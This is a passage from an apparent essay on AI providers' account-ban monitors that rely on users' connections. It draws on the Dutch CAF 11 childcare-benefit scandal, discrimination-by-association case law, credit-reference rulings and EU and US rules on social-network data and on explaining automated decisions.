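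The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reconstructs the order of events. The municipal health service had raised concerns about the agency in 2011, and the team visited 16 childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014 officials decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents who used the agency. They did not visit the agency itself until May, and after consulting fraud investigators and prosecutors, they concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there. In July the tax administration began writing to the parents anyway, demanding proof of their claims and telling those receiving the allowance that payments would stop.

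The officials had some reason for concern. *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), by the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, a committee that advised the government on the case, describes missing contracts and timesheets that recorded childcare on 29 February in non-leap years. But the team had looked at the files of only about ten parents. Staff suspected all the other parents because they used the same agency, and stopped the current payments before assessing anyone individually.

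The checks that followed were designed to find fault. A senior colleague rechecked files in which staff had found nothing wrong, but not files that had failed. Staff did not ask parents for missing papers because they feared that parents would fabricate them. The law also made parents responsible for mistakes by the agency and the childminder, and the tax administration could reclaim a whole year's allowance if a parent had left part of the cost unpaid. The advisory committee called this "institutional bias" because the suspicion came from being in the CAF 11 file, not from anything the parents had done.

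| CAF 11 | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents | 302 |
| Yearly allowances at stake, 2012 to 2014 | 790 |
| Allowances for 2013 that officials left unchanged | 10 of 292 |
| Objections by parents | 471 |
| Objections that led to at least a partial change | 235 |
| Time taken to decide half of the objections | 420 days |
| Allowances still to be repaid after objections and appeals | 539 |
| Total to be repaid | About €2.9 million |

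Parents objected to roughly three quarters of the reductions, and officials eventually changed more than a third of all reductions, even though early guidance told staff they could probably grant almost nothing. The figures do not show how many parents were innocent. In 156 of the 235 successful objections, the parent still owed money, on average about €5,200. Some parents had broken real rules, for example by taking turns looking after each other's children. Others had lost their claims over missing signatures or incomplete proof of payment.

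An internal evaluation by the tax administration in February 2014 described the clients in such cases as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee found no figures to support this ratio, and the official who had used it said it was an assumption and a warning that the innocent would suffer with the guilty. The head of the tax administration accepted the approach. Even if the ratio had been right, one in five of these clients would have been innocent and still faced a fraud investigation with little chance of a fair hearing.

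The Council of State, the highest administrative court, later ruled that the tax administration had stopped the payments unlawfully. In October 2019 it also abandoned its earlier support for reclaiming the full allowance over small errors. The parliamentary inquiry found that acting against groups had seriously breached the principle that the state should consider people's individual circumstances. It blamed legislators and judges as well as officials. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the state secretary for finance accepted that the tax administration had been biased and had gone beyond the limits of enforcement.

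CAF 11 was one of 170 such investigations concerning benefits. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), which covers a later parliamentary inquiry into the wider affair.

The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen repeated in its final report, *Omzien in verwondering 2*, that the biased checks had harmed the parents more than the sudden stop in payments that preceded them. This is the most useful finding for an AI provider because it weakens the assumption that reviews do little harm and can therefore safely be triggered by a weak connection. In the earlier invented example, reviewers wrongly banned 2% of the innocent users they examined. With the other figures unchanged, reviews do more harm than good once that share exceeds about 4.3%. A reviewer who starts out believing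 that something must be wrong with an account could easily exceed that.

### When members can fairly share a penalty

A penalty for a whole organisation is sometimes justified. Anthropic banned the studio behind the fake dating apps, along with its employees' accounts, and the employees would struggle to argue that the deception had nothing to do with them. They differ from a parent in the CAF 11 file in what they controlled, knew, gained and could have prevented.

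| Person | Control | Knowledge | Gain | Power to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee whose colleague misuses an account | None | Usually none | None | Little |
| Administrator of the company's accounts | Over who has access | Only if someone tells them | Usually none | Considerable, once they know |
| Parent who used the childminding agency | None over the agency's records | Little | Perhaps too large an allowance | Little, except by leaving |
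| Engineer who builds fake personas for a dating app | Over their own work | Probably | Wages | Can refuse to take part |
| Scientist in a disguised weapons programme | Over their own experiments | None | Wages | Little, unless they learn its purpose |

The case for a penalty is strongest against a person who had both control and knowledge, because they are responsible for their own conduct and the provider hardly needs to mention the organisation. Gain alone is a much weaker ground. A parent who received too much because of an agency's mistake can fairly be asked to return the excess, but taking back the whole year's allowance is a punishment and needs evidence that the parent did something wrong.

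Power to prevent misuse matters mainly for people whose job includes preventing it. An ordinary employee has no right to read a colleague's conversations, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing misuse there. An administrator can remove a user, but only after learning of a problem. If the provider tells the administrator which account is causing concern and the company does nothing for a week, the company is partly responsible. The argument is stronger under OpenAI's terms for biologists, because the organisation has agreed in advance to watch for misuse and report it. If it ignored a warning, suspending its special access would be fair even to members who had followed the rules, because they had that access only through the organisation's promise. Ignoring the warning would not justify closing those members' ordinary accounts.

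The threat of a collective penalty gives a company a reason to supervise its staff only if the company can find out what the rule is and act in time. Belo learned of the problem when it lost access, and the email did not identify the rule. Collective penalties can also be abused. The agricultural company's employee noted that a disgruntled colleague could get the whole business banned on purpose.

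A collective ban also harms many people to stop one. With the earlier invented figures of 50 units of harm for a wrongful ban and 100 units prevented by banning a misuser, banning 70 employees to stop one would do 3,450 units of harm to the other 69. If the provider knows which employee it is, banning that account prevents the same 100 units. If the organisation directs the misuse, banning one account may not prevent the harm, because the organisation can move the work to another employee's account. The provider then needs evidence about the organisation, such as instructions from managers or several employees working on parts of the same harmful project.

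The hardest case is when a provider has good evidence of serious danger from inside an organisation but cannot tell who is responsible. If someone at a virology institute appears to be making a pathogen more transmissible, warning the administrator may also warn the culprit. As a reasonable precaution, the provider could then block dangerous biology requests from the whole institute for a day or two, while still allowing email drafting and data analysis. This would slightly burden many innocent people without accusing any of them. The longer the block lasts, the more the provider owes it to them to try to find out who was involved.

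## When connections stand in for race, religion or origin

Suppose a virologist in Berlin grew up in Iran. When the virologist's parents visited last year, they opened an account on the family tablet, and they kept using the account after they went home. The provider does not offer its model in Iran, so it banned the account. The virologist now has a tie to a banned account, as do many other people with relatives in Iran. A monitor that treats such ties as suspicious will flag Iranians abroad far more often than their neighbours, even if its data do not include birthplaces.

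Discrimination by association means treating someone worse because the people they are connected to have a protected characteristic, such as their race or religion. Guilt by association means treating someone worse because of what those people did. The two can overlap when ties to rule-breakers are much more common in one ethnic or religious group, because the ties can then act as a proxy for membership in that group.

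### How ties reveal a hidden trait

People's contacts are often of their own race, religion or nationality, so a monitor whose data omits these traits may still be able to infer them from a user's contacts. Suppose that users belong to two equally large groups and that each contact has an 80% chance of being from the user's own group. Someone who knows the groups of five of a user's contacts and guesses that the user belongs to the majority group among them will be right about 94% of the time. If the chance is only 60%, the guess will be right about 68% of the time with five contacts and about 85% with 25.

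A monitor can use this pattern without data on anyone's race, religion or origin. People whose ties are mostly to each other form a cluster in the network, and a model may learn that accounts in one cluster are often banned. It will then give a new member of that cluster a higher score. The model's designers may never find out that most people in the cluster attend the same mosque or come from the same country.

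### Equal conduct, unequal suspicion

A small invented network shows how this can hurt a group whose members behave no worse than anyone else. Groups A and B have ten members each. Each group stands in its own circle, and each member has ties only to the two people beside them. Each group has two misusers, on opposite sides of its circle.

The provider has reviewed everyone in group A, perhaps because of an old complaint about one member, but only half of group B. It now flags anyone connected to a known misuser.

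| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| People reviewed | 10 | 5 |
| Misusers found | 2 | 1 |
| Innocent people flagged | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Innocent people in group A are twice as likely to be flagged, even though every tie is real and every known misuser is guilty. Score propagation would extend the extra suspicion to more people in group A's social circle.

In a larger network, let a and b be the shares of groups A and B that the provider has identified as misusers, and let h be the share of each person's ties that stay within their own group. If the groups are equally large, known misusers make up this share of the average person's contacts:

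Group A: ha + (1 − h)b

Group B: hb + (1 − h)a

If a provider has identified a share a of group A and a share b of group B as misusers, and a share h of ties stay within a group, then the share of a person's contacts who are known misusers differs between the groups by (2h − 1)(a − b). The difference is zero if people mix at random (h = 0.5) or if the provider has identified the same share of each group (a = b). If a is 2%, b is 1% and h is 90%, known misusers make up 1.9% of the contacts of people in group A and 1.1% for people in group B.

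The formula doesn't show whether a is higher because group A contains more misusers or because the provider looked harder there. Finding out would require randomly chosen reviews, as with the insurer's fraud records.

### Why averaging can sharpen group differences

Many network models average a feature over each person's contacts, which can make a faint difference between groups much clearer. Suppose the hours at which people work have nothing to do with misuse but differ slightly between the two groups, with averages half a standard deviation apart. The groups overlap so much that a model given only one person's hours can guess that person's group correctly about 60% of the time.

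Now suppose that everyone has 25 contacts, 20 from their own group and 5 from the other, and that the model averages the contacts' hours. The mixed contacts shrink the gap between the groups to 60% of its original size. But averaging also cuts the random variation to a fifth, because individual differences mostly cancel out. Relative to that variation, the gap is now three times as large (0.6 × 5), and the model can predict the group correctly about 77% of the time. With k contacts who vary independently, a share h of them from the person's own group, the gap relative to the variation grows by a factor of (2h − 1)√k.

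Averaging doesn't harm anyone by itself, and it can improve detection because it makes a real sign of misuse clearer if misusers cluster together. It becomes dangerous when a model learns from records in which one group has more known misusers because the provider investigated it more. Distinguishing the groups then helps the model match those records, and averaging makes them easier to distinguish.

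Enyan Dai and Suhang Wang observed such an effect in a 2021 study of graph neural networks, which repeatedly combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. They used profiles from Pokec, a Slovak social network, to predict users' field of work. The graph neural networks' predictions differed more between users from different regions than those of an ordinary neural network that did not use friendship data. Dai and Wang then trained a second network to predict a user's region from the first one's internal calculations, and trained the first to make those predictions fail. This reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy.

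An AI provider could try the same method, but it would have to choose its measure of fairness carefully. One common measure compares the share of known misusers that a monitor catches in each group. If the provider found those misusers by investigating some groups more than others, the monitor could do well on this measure while flagging far more innocent people in one group.

### Redlining and the neighbours' race

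Lenders judged people by their neighbours long before graph neural networks existed. In the 1930s a US federal agency mapped cities and shaded in red the areas it considered riskiest for mortgages, including many Black neighbourhoods. These maps gave redlining its name. The practice can harm a reliable borrower of any race who lives in an area marked as risky.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 now forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion and national origin. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Part 1002* extends this ban to the race, religion and other protected traits of people the applicant has ties to. A lender may not reject an applicant because of the applicant's dealings with members of a certain religion, the national origin of tenants in a building the applicant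 wants to finance, or the race of the applicant's neighbours.

A lender that lowered an applicant's score for having Muslim contacts would plainly break this rule. The rule does not directly address a lender that counts contacts who have defaulted, even if most of them happen to be Muslim. Under the same commentary, a lender may consider immigration status and laws that restrict dealings with a country's citizens, but may not refuse applicants merely for coming from that country.

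### A white applicant in a mainly Black area

The Cherry case concerned a lender that used the repayment record of an applicant's neighbours, not their race. Mrs Cherry, a white woman who lived in a mainly non-white part of Atlanta, applied to the oil company Amoco for a petrol credit card. Amoco's computer scored applicants on 38 factors, one of which was the company's experience with customers in the same postal area. It gave her area the lowest rating on a scale of 1 to 5 and rejected her. With a rating of 3 and everything else unchanged, she would have got the card.

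In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia rejected Amoco's argument that a white woman could not sue over discrimination against Black people. The Act protects "any applicant", and Congress did not limit it to discrimination based on the applicant's own race. If Amoco's ratings discriminated against Black neighbourhoods, they had harmed her too.

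She lost at trial the following year. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), the same court accepted that a plaintiff could rely on the effects of a lender's practice without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. But her expert had compared rejection rates with the share of non-white residents in each low-rated area. This comparison tested all 38 factors together, so it could not isolate the effect of the postal ratings. The expert also had no data on the people who applied.

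The court suggested that Mrs Cherry could have made a better comparison by showing that, among people with enough income to qualify for a card, the ratings penalised a high percentage of Black people but only a low percentage of white people. Amoco would then have had to show that the ratings made its predictions more accurate. If nearly all Black residents lived in low-rated areas and nearly all white residents elsewhere, the court would have been willing to treat the postal area as a mere substitute for race.

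It saw no such pattern, partly because 60% of the people in the low-rated areas were white. That figure is weak evidence unless it is compared with the white share of Atlanta's whole population. If Atlanta as a whole had three white residents for every Black one, a low-rated population that was 60% white and 40% Black would mean that Black residents were twice as likely as white residents to live in a low-rated area. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it defended its monitor by saying that most of the people the monitor flags belong to the majority.

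### US liability for unintended effects

A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but falls much more heavily on a protected group. For almost fifty years, Regulation B treated such practices as potentially unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no alternative with a less unequal effect could reasonably meet that need as well.

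The federal government has abandoned this position for credit. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used the theory and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, removed the old test from the regulation. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

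The dispute over the rule is mainly about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB argues that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims where a law refers to the consequences of an action, and that the Act contains no such language. Opponents reply that Congress copied the Act's wording from employment law soon after the Court had allowed disparate-impact claims in that field, and that a Senate report includes an express statement that courts could look at effects.

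A practical disagreement over the proposal also matters for automated monitors. Many of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, and some commenters warned that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that liability for effects could burden AI developers and discourage models that would expand access to credit. It also worried that lenders would balance outcomes by race to avoid being sued.

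The rule still prohibits lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies to favour or disadvantage a protected group. It also leaves the commentary on people associated with the applicant unchanged. But it does not cover proxies that nobody chose. If a model learns from its data that ties within one ethnic cluster predict default, and its designers neither know nor care what the cluster is, rejected applicants have no claim under the Act as the CFPB reads it.

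Courts may not accept that reading. Two federal appeals courts have held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed so without deciding, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls the outcome in court unclear. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such case.

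Lenders cannot ignore unequal effects, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and some state laws allow them over credit. But these claims were hard to win even under the old rule. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *A.B. & S. Auto Serv. v. South Shore Bank* describes a lender that refused a $230,000 loan because of five arrests, none of which had led to a conviction. The applicants argued that asking about criminal history disproportionately affected African-American men, but the court ruled for the lender in 1997 without a trial.

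This credit law does not normally cover an AI provider that refuses to answer a question about viruses. An older federal statute, Section 1981, prohibits racial discrimination in private contracts, but the Supreme Court has limited it to intentional discrimination. A provider that screened out people with Iranian contacts because it distrusted Iranians would be taking a serious legal risk, while one whose monitor did so by accident would face much less federal legal risk.

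### Coleman and CHEZ

European Union law gives more protection against accidental effects, and it also protects people outside the disadvantaged group. In the first important case, *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008), Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London with a disabled son, said her employer had treated her worse than colleagues whose children were not disabled. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on direct discrimination and harassment at work could cover her, even though she was not disabled, if the employer had treated her worse because of her son's disability.

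The Court went further in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). CHEZ, an electricity company, normally installed customers' meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them on pylons six or seven metres up to prevent tampering and theft. Anelia Nikolova ran a shop there and could not read her meter. She was not Roma, but the Court held that she could rely on the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

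This protection also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a practice if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court accepted that preventing theft and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but left the Bulgarian court to decide whether CHEZ could have achieved them in a less harmful way. The Court also indicated that the harm was probably disproportionate to these aims, since the high meters stigmatised the whole district and stopped customers from checking their consumption.

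CHEZ is close to a pure case of guilt by association. The company had raised every resident's meter, whether or not the resident had ever tampered with one, and the Court took this as a sign that CHEZ regarded all the residents as potential thieves. The Court also noted that CHEZ had treated the thefts as common knowledge instead of producing evidence of them. A provider would be in a similar position if it restricted everyone behind a set of addresses because abuse from there was supposedly common knowledge.

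The ban applies to services offered to the public, which should include a subscription to an AI model. It covers racial and ethnic origin but not nationality as such, so it may prohibit a practice that disadvantages ethnic Persians but not a rule against Iranian citizens. EU legislation on religious discrimination is mostly limited to work, although national laws may go further.

### Affinity profiling

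Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, has applied this case law to online advertising. Advertisers often sort people by their assumed interests instead of asking about their ethnicity or religion, a practice Wachter calls affinity profiling. For example, a company may place someone in a group interested in African-American culture and then claim it has inferred nothing about the person's race.

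Wachter argues that discrimination by association can answer this defence. If a company treats people worse because it associates them with a protected group, it should not matter whether they belong to that group. People would not have to reveal their religion or ethnicity to complain, and those the company had misclassified could complain too.

For AI monitors, the argument is strongest when the group is recognisable. Suppose a monitor raises the scores of people whose contacts mostly write in Persian. An Iranian virologist and a German student of Persian poetry would both be worse off because of their links to the same ethnic group, and neither should have to prove their ancestry.

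It is less clear how far the argument should apply. Many clusters in a network consist of people who play the same game or use the same phone company. Almost every cluster will contain somewhat more members of one ethnic group than another. If any difference counted as association with the group, nearly every use of ties would need a legal justification. A court would have to decide how strong the connection between the cluster and the protected group must be, much the same question the Georgia court asked about postal areas.

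### When an accurate signal has unequal effects

A provider could reply that its monitor finds real misusers and that a difference between groups does not prove the monitor unfair. Both the EU test and the old US test allow this defense, but the provider has to show that the signal serves a legitimate need and that no less harmful method would meet that need well enough.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 users in group A and 90,000 in group B, and 0.1% of each group misuse the service. The provider compares two rules for choosing accounts to review. The first selects accounts with any tie to a banned account, and the second selects only those that share a device or payment card with one.

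| | Any tie | Shared device or card |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers found, out of 100 | 60 | 57 |
| Innocent users reviewed in group A | 8% | 1.5% |
| Innocent users reviewed in group B | 2% | 1% |
| Total accounts reviewed | About 2,660 | About 1,110 |

A fair comparison of the two rules would assume the same number of reviews for each, used as well as possible. The first rule finds three more misusers, but it also requires about 1,550 more reviews. If the provider adopted the second rule and used those reviews on other accounts whose requests looked suspicious, it could probably find three more misusers and still burden group A much less.

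The provider should also check how strongly the tie indicates misuse in each group. Suppose the first rule finds 60 misusers: 4 of the 10 in group A and 56 of the 90 in group B. The likelihood ratio is then 40% / 8% = 5 in group A and about 62% / 2% = 31 in group B. A monitor that used one ratio for everyone would greatly overstate the evidence against people in group A.

Using a separate ratio for each ethnic group would be more accurate, but it would treat people differently because of their ethnicity, which may itself be unlawful. A safer remedy is to find out why the signal is weak in group A and correct the cause for everyone. In the Iranian example, the provider could stop counting ties to accounts it banned only because of their location. This would help the virologist in Berlin without requiring data on where anyone was born.

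To make its case, a provider would therefore need to measure:

- how often the monitor flags innocent people in each group
- how many misusers the relational signal finds that the person's own conduct would not reveal
- how strong the signal is within each group, using randomly chosen reviews
- how well less unequal signals would do with the same number of reviewers

Measuring a difference between groups requires some information about who belongs to each. The Federal Reserve Board's *Part 202—Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a parallel version of the regulation, generally forbids lenders to ask about race or religion but makes an exception for voluntary questions in a self-test of their compliance. Some lenders instead estimate the make-up of their applicants statistically. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue this, but it declined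 to add that to the rule. An AI provider could invite a random sample of users to answer a voluntary survey and keep the answers away from the monitor and its reviewers.

Such a survey would measure the burden much better than the benefit. Nearly all users are innocent, so the share of a group that a monitor flags is almost the same as the share of its innocent members flagged. A thousand volunteers from group A would be enough to tell a flag rate of 8% from one of 2%. But at a base rate of 0.1%, a random thousand would contain only about one misuser, far too few to show how well the signal works. Even if the provider somehow identified all ten misusers in group A, finding ties for four of them would be consistent with a true rate between about 12% and 74%.

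Scams and resale are more common than misuse of dangerous biology, so a provider may be able to collect enough cases to justify a signal that flags one group more than others. For dangerous biology, it may have clear evidence that one group bears most of the reviews but almost no evidence of what those reviews achieve. It could still defend using a tie directly connected to the suspected misuse, such as two accounts working on the same dangerous protocol, but it would struggle to defend a general suspicion of people based on where their relatives live.

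## What the law lets a decision-maker take from other people's records

Equality law addresses which groups a decision harms. Other laws restrict which records a company may use, or require it to explain a refusal. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for lending, where companies have kept files on people's debts for decades and have sometimes counted one person's debts against another person.

### A stranger's debt

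In 1985 an accountant, Simon Jones, sold his house to a Mr Watson. Three years later a building society refused Jones a cheque guarantee card after consulting CCN, a British credit reference agency. CCN's file on Jones included a 1987 court judgment against Watson. The two men had lived at the same address at different times and had no other connection.

The names are invented, but the example comes from a real complaint described in *CCN Systems Limited and The Data Protection Registrar*, a February 1991 decision of the UK's Data Protection Tribunal. CCN disputed some details but agreed that such things could happen, because it deliberately searched its records by address. It refused to delete the entry because the judgment against Watson was genuine, and only added a note that the judgment did not refer to Jones. Any later judgment against Watson would presumably have appeared in Jones's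 file without a note.

The Data Protection Registrar, who enforced the UK's privacy law, had ordered CCN to stop supplying financial information about anyone except the applicant when it searched an address. The law required companies to process personal data "fairly", and CCN argued that its searches were fair because they helped lenders predict default.

The tribunal accepted lenders' testimony that a stranger's debts helped predict default, even without any apparent causal link to the applicant. Peter Turvey, an actuary, pointed out that age and marital status also predict default without causing it. Only one witness suggested a reason for the pattern: people with bad debts sometimes get a relative with a clean record to borrow for them. That cannot explain a link between Jones and Watson. Perhaps successive residents of a house tend to have similar incomes.

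A manager at Midland Bank said that the bank used other people's records to assess new applicants for personal loans, but not existing customers, because it already knew enough about its customers. This fits the later call-network study, in which contacts' arrears added nothing once the model had the borrower's own bank and calling data. Address searches were also easy because the agency did not need the applicant's name.

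CCN warned that without this information lenders would either suffer more defaults or turn away more people who would have repaid. The Data Protection Tribunal took this seriously but still found the searches unfair, because the law existed mainly to protect the person whose data a company processed. Three months later, in *Infolink Limited and The Data Protection Registrar*, the Tribunal explained that the applicant's interests were the most important consideration but not the only one.

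CCN also argued that it was only a "conduit pipe" for information, and that lenders chose how to use it. The tribunal rejected this because CCN had designed the searches. For some lenders, it also calculated the score and returned a decision to accept or reject the applicant. A company that sells AI providers a list of suspicious accounts might make the same argument.

### Which records the agencies could still use

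The tribunal thought the Registrar's total ban went too far. If a father and son called Robert Jones live together, an agency looking for one may find the other by mistake. Research for the Registrar found that about 8% of households with more than one person contained two people with the same surname and first initial. The tribunal therefore replaced the ban with narrower orders. The table summarises the final version for Infolink, which took effect on 31 July 1993.

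| Person whose debts appear at the applicant's address | Could the agency supply the record? |
|---|---|
| Someone with the same or a very similar name who lived there at the same time | Yes, unless it had reason to believe this was not the applicant |
| A relative with the same surname in the same household | Yes, unless it had reason to believe they had no financial connection |
| A relative with a different surname in the same household | Only if it already had information suggesting that they lived as one family |
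| An unrelated lodger with a different name | No |
| Someone who lived there at a different time | No |

One of CCN's managing directors called the outcome a compromise in Bibby's *Guilt by association in credit records*, a newspaper report from shortly before the change. The compromise lasted for years. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2004), a minister still described agencies as free to supply information about family members in the same household.

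The research that the Data Protection Tribunal cited gave limited support for including relatives. It found an association between husbands' and wives' repayment records, but this association accounted for only a small proportion of arrears. The link between other household members was much weaker, if it existed at all. The tribunal said it based its decision on what people would widely recognise as fair, not on predictive value. It therefore excluded some evidence that helped predict default and allowed some that may not have.

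An AI provider should not copy the family rule. A son's debts may affect what his mother can repay because members of a household often share money, but they are seldom responsible for each other's chatbot requests. The rulings offer a more useful principle, that a connection should be relevant to the decision being made. Shared finances are relevant to a loan, and a shared account or project would be relevant to AI misuse.

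Two other parts of the orders would also work well for AI providers. Agencies had to check that people had lived at an address at the same time, and a similar check would prevent a provider from linking successive users of one network address. Once an agency had good reason to believe that two people were not financially connected, it also had to stop supplying one's debts in the other's file, where previously it had only added a note. A provider that clears a virologist on appeal should likewise remove the virologist's tie to a stranger from its monitor, or the same tie may get the virologist flagged again.

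Infolink's evidence also suggests why companies might not make these changes voluntarily. Infolink had introduced a search that needed only a postcode and house number because competitors' address searches had put it at a commercial disadvantage.

### Friends' credit scores

New York went further for social media. A law that the governor signed on 25 November 2019, according to Orrick's *New York blocks use of social networks in credit decisions* (2019), applies to credit reference agencies and licensed lenders. The current text for agencies, in New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 380-J*, stops them from collecting or keeping three things in a consumer's file:

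- the creditworthiness of people in the consumer's social network, for the purpose of judging the consumer
- the average creditworthiness of those people
- any group score that is not the consumer's own

The ban on these scores is strict but covers few kinds of tie. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5294* (2019) defines the members of a social network as people the consumer has authorised to join their "social media communications and network". This includes a Facebook friend but not a stranger who shares the consumer's network address. The words "any group score" might cover more, such as an average for a postal area.

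The law also makes no exception for favourable information, so an agency may not use friends' excellent credit to help a young borrower with no credit record. This rules out the favourable-only scoring that Óskarsdóttir and colleagues proposed. Such borrowers lose a possible advantage, but nobody has to worry that a lender will count a lack of friends with excellent credit against them.

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to assess consumers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may get it from the consumer and from outside sources, but "social networks shall not be considered as an external source". Article 19, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, forbids lenders from processing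 social network data they find in credit databases.

The directive does not define social networks in these articles, so it is unclear whether the term covers phone records like those in the call-network study. Even if it does not, a lender would struggle to show that the arrears of everyone an applicant phones are necessary information about the applicant's finances. The directive does let lenders consider a couple's joint ability to repay if both apply for the loan, in which case each partner has chosen to be assessed with the other.

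The rules began to apply on 20 November 2026, but Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reports that implementation still varies between countries. A directive generally needs national legislation to take effect. In October, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that the European Commission had given Spain two months to adapt its law.

None of these rules stops an AI provider from considering a user's contacts, because access to a chatbot is not credit. But they show that lawmakers have been willing to exclude information that might improve predictions. Lenders may lose little accuracy if they can check an applicant's income and debts instead, while an AI provider assessing a new account may have nothing comparable to check.

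### The right to a reason

People can hardly complain about a company's use of a forbidden record if they never learn of it. US lenders have to send an "adverse action" notice when they refuse credit, and the notice must either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

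The duty has limits. The official commentary, which America's Credit Unions quotes, allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, but the CFPB's interpretation does not require a particular number. If a lender wrote "record of an associated person", that might be specific enough to alert the applicant to a problem, but the applicant would not learn who the person was or what they had done.

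The CFPB (2023) advised that lenders using complex models cannot meet their duty to give reasons by ticking the nearest one on a sample checklist if it does not accurately describe what they considered. The agency withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not remove the duty, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

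The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives EU residents broader rights that are not limited to credit. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

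In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a negative assessment of a woman who was then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

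The ruling weakens the defence that CCN tried three decades earlier. An AI provider that buys risk scores, or pays an outside company to review accounts, cannot assume that dividing the work takes the decision outside Article 22.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how changes in her personal data would have altered the result.

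### When the reason is about someone else

This kind of explanation is easy to give when the relevant fact is the applicant's income. It is harder when the provider would have to tell the virologist, "We would have let you continue if your sister's account had not been banned for fraud." That would help the virologist challenge the decision but would also reveal the sister's conduct.

The British agencies ran into this problem. When applicants asked for their files, Infolink followed official advice and gave them everything it might have sent to a lender, including other people's debts. The Data Protection Tribunal describes a woman who learned from CCN about a court judgment against her middle-aged son, who had not lived with her for over thirty years. She resented being told about it, and her son had even more reason to object.

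Disclosure could also mislead people. Applicants whose files contained only other people's debts assumed that those debts had caused the refusal. One of them had been unemployed when he applied for the loan, which may also have contributed to the refusal.

An AI provider can choose how much to reveal. The table shows how each level of detail helps an innocent user and what its drawbacks are.

| Explanation | What an innocent user can do with it | What it reveals |
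|---|---|---|
| "Your account broke our rules" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, but it may be false |
| "We linked your account to one we banned" | Deny the link and offer proof of identity | That another account exists |
| "Both accounts used one payment card" | Report a stolen card or explain that it belongs to a family or employer | Perhaps the other person's identity, and one of the provider's detection methods |
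| The other user's name and conduct | Challenge every part of the decision | The other user's private information |

The second explanation will often be enough for a first appeal, because the virologist can prove their identity without learning anything about the other user. The third is better if the card is in dispute. But someone who shares a card only with their spouse will immediately know whose account it was. If the ban was for seeking help with threats or stalking, that knowledge might put someone in danger.

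Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on explanations that involve trade secrets. This procedure protects the sister better than full disclosure would and still gives the virologist a chance at an explanation, but it is too slow for someone whose experiment is next week. Providers could have an independent reviewer make the same decision.

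A provider has a stronger case for hiding how it found a link between users than for hiding that it found one. A fraudster who is told exactly which record exposed the network will avoid leaving that record next time. But a persistent fraudster will learn from the ban itself that the provider found a link, so hiding this mostly disadvantages people who have no idea why they were banned.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

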